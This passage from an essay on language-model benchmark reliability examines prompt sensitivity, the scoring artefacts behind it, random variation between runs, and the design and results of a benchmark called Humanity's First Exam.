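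The programming results are harder to interpret. Word-level edits cut Llama 3.3 70B's score on HumanEval from 47.56% to 1.83%. The models copied errors such as "numbe r" for "number" into their programs, which then would not run. A human programmer would probably repair such words. But the checks on whether the edits preserved meaning covered only multiple-choice questions, and a broken name in a program can matter more than a misspelt word in a question.

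### Wrong answers and unreadable ones

A program that scores a model's answers can mark a correct answer wrong because its format is unusual. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that such rigid scoring caused much of the prompt sensitivity reported in earlier studies. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each, and scored most of the answers in two ways.

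The older method for multiple-choice questions takes the option to which the model assigns the highest probability, rather than scoring a written answer. One template includes the instruction to reply "I have chosen option [choice]". A model that follows this instruction will begin with "I", so the probability of a bare "B" at that point may not reflect its choice. For answers about stories, the older method counts shared words, so "Fifty years" gets only half the full score when the recorded answer is "50 years".

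In the newer method, another language model checks the full response against the question and the correct answer. Hua and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge. On ARC, the accuracy of Gemma 2, a small Google model, ranged from 25% to 90% across prompt templates under the older method, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was about half a point.

The rankings also became steadier. The table gives the average rank correlation between templates for four open models. The last column comes from human annotators, who marked Gemma 2's answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates.

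| Benchmark | Rank correlation, option probabilities | Rank correlation, judge | Questions with the same human verdict under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |

A judge is not always necessary. On a set of competition maths problems, a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave rankings as stable as the judge's.

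Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artefact of scoring. Their evidence supports this for average scores but less so for individual questions. Across all six benchmarks, switching among the 12 templates changed the human verdict at least once for 27% of questions, and for nearly half of GPQA questions. An average can stay steady while individual answers change, as happened when Zhang, Koyejo and Yang put nonsense before questions.

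The objection applies to Sclar and colleagues, who scored answers by option probabilities or by checking whether the response began with the expected words. When Hua and colleagues tested a chat version of Llama 2, scoring with the judge reduced the standard deviation across prompts from 14 points to 2. Some of the 76-point spread may therefore be due to scoring, although Sclar and colleagues used different tasks and put solved examples in the prompt.

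Brittlebench is less exposed because the models it tests write out an answer in full. But they must put the chosen letter between two tags, and a correct answer anywhere else counts as wrong. This probably explains some of the largest drops in accuracy. With solved examples and quotation marks in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.67%. Random guessing among four or five options would score 20% to 25%, so many of its responses probably contained no readable answer.

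Scoring may also have affected the results for Claude Opus 4.5. The reasoning experiment left out questions when the program could not extract an answer. In that experiment, Claude scored 92.00% on the unedited questions without written reasoning, compared with 78.64% in the main results. The three word-level edits lowered its score by 2.79 points, compared with an average of 5.11 in the main results. The comparison is only suggestive, because the experiment also seems to have given more weight to the larger benchmarks, which may account for part of the difference.

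A missing tag matters to a company whose software reads the model's output, but it is a failure to follow a format and gives little evidence of whether the model understood the question. Brittlebench would show which kind of failure is more common if it reported unreadable answers separately from wrong ones.

The two studies mostly agree on paraphrasing. Hua and colleagues mainly reworded the instructions and changed how the options were labelled, and found little effect on average accuracy. In Brittlebench, every model except GPT-5 lost less than 1.2 points from paraphrasing without solved examples in the prompt. With solved examples, some open-weight models lost more, up to 4.25 points for Llama 3.1 70B. Hua and colleagues did not test typos or deleted words, so their results do not undermine the evidence that such errors lower scores. Misspelled words also split into unfamiliar tokens,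 a problem that a more lenient judge cannot fix.

### Random variation between runs

A language model may answer the same prompt differently because it usually picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it has calculated. Developers can reduce this variation by setting the temperature, which controls the randomness, to zero. Romanou and colleagues did so for Claude Opus 4.5, but even at that setting, commercial services can return different answers to identical requests.

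Brittlebench runs each prompt once, so it cannot distinguish a change caused by the wording from one caused by chance. For example, a model might answer two questions, each in four wordings. It has a 50% chance of answering the first correctly in any wording, but it always answers the second correctly in two wordings and wrongly in the other two. One run of each wording could easily give two correct answers out of four for both questions. Both would then add the same amount to the variance attributed to the prompt, even though the wording affects only the second.

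Repeated runs can separate the two. If qⱼ is the chance of a correct answer under wording j, the variance within a question has two sources:

variance within a question = variance of qⱼ between wordings + average of qⱼ(1 − qⱼ)

For question E, the variance between wordings is zero and the average of qⱼ(1 − qⱼ) is 0.25. For question F, the variance is 0.25 and the average is zero. A tester has to run each wording several times to estimate both terms. Romanou and colleagues therefore describe their prompt part as an upper limit on the effect of wording. The 63% figure for rankings has the same uncertainty, since they did not measure how often rerunning the unedited questions would change the order.

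For each question, a tester who ran the original and 15 edited versions ten times each would need 160 answers instead of one.

### Sixteen correct answers to simple questions

Google's Humanity's First Exam builds repetition into its scoring. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, arranged its 544 prompts into 136 families of four. Each family has a seed question and three variations. As Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, explains, the variations change the wording, objects or layout but keep the underlying logic. The exam has two family scores:

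- family pass@4 is the share of families that a model solves at least once in four attempts
- family pass⁴ is the share in which it answers all four prompts correctly on all four attempts, which takes 16 correct answers

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The top five answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try and had a family pass@4 of 100%, but their family pass⁴ averaged 85.8%, so they could solve every family but not reliably. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, had a family pass⁴ of 92.4%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest model scored 18.6%.

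Errors again clustered on particular questions. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of prompts correctly on a single try. If its errors were independent, it would get all 16 answers right in about 70% of families (0.978¹⁶), but the actual share was well above that.

A model can fail family pass⁴ either because it answers the same prompt differently on another attempt or because it cannot handle one of the variations. Comparing family pass⁴ with the share of individual prompts that the model answers correctly on all four attempts would help separate these two causes. The variations also differ in content, so some may be harder than others. In this respect they resemble the GSM-Symbolic variants more than Brittlebench's edits.

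Models score lower on these questions than they would on everyday questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a seed only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four attempts. They also required that a failure seem absurd for such a capable system. Two of the five models came from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. If new models share weaknesses with their predecessors, this mix may have favoured OpenAI's models slightly.

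The questions are easy for people, but not trivial. At least three of four human raters answered each seed question correctly, and the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. The top models scored higher on a single try, though they were also answering the variations. The raters' average doesn't measure how often a person would get all 16 answers right.

The exam is also more a test of vision than of wording. Visual mistakes accounted for 73% of wrong answers. According to Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, 31% of wrong answers came from misjudging a position, direction or path in an image, and 23% from miscounting objects. Extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text. Only 57 of the 136 families consist entirely of text, so a model's overall score is a poor measure of how well it handles reworded questions.
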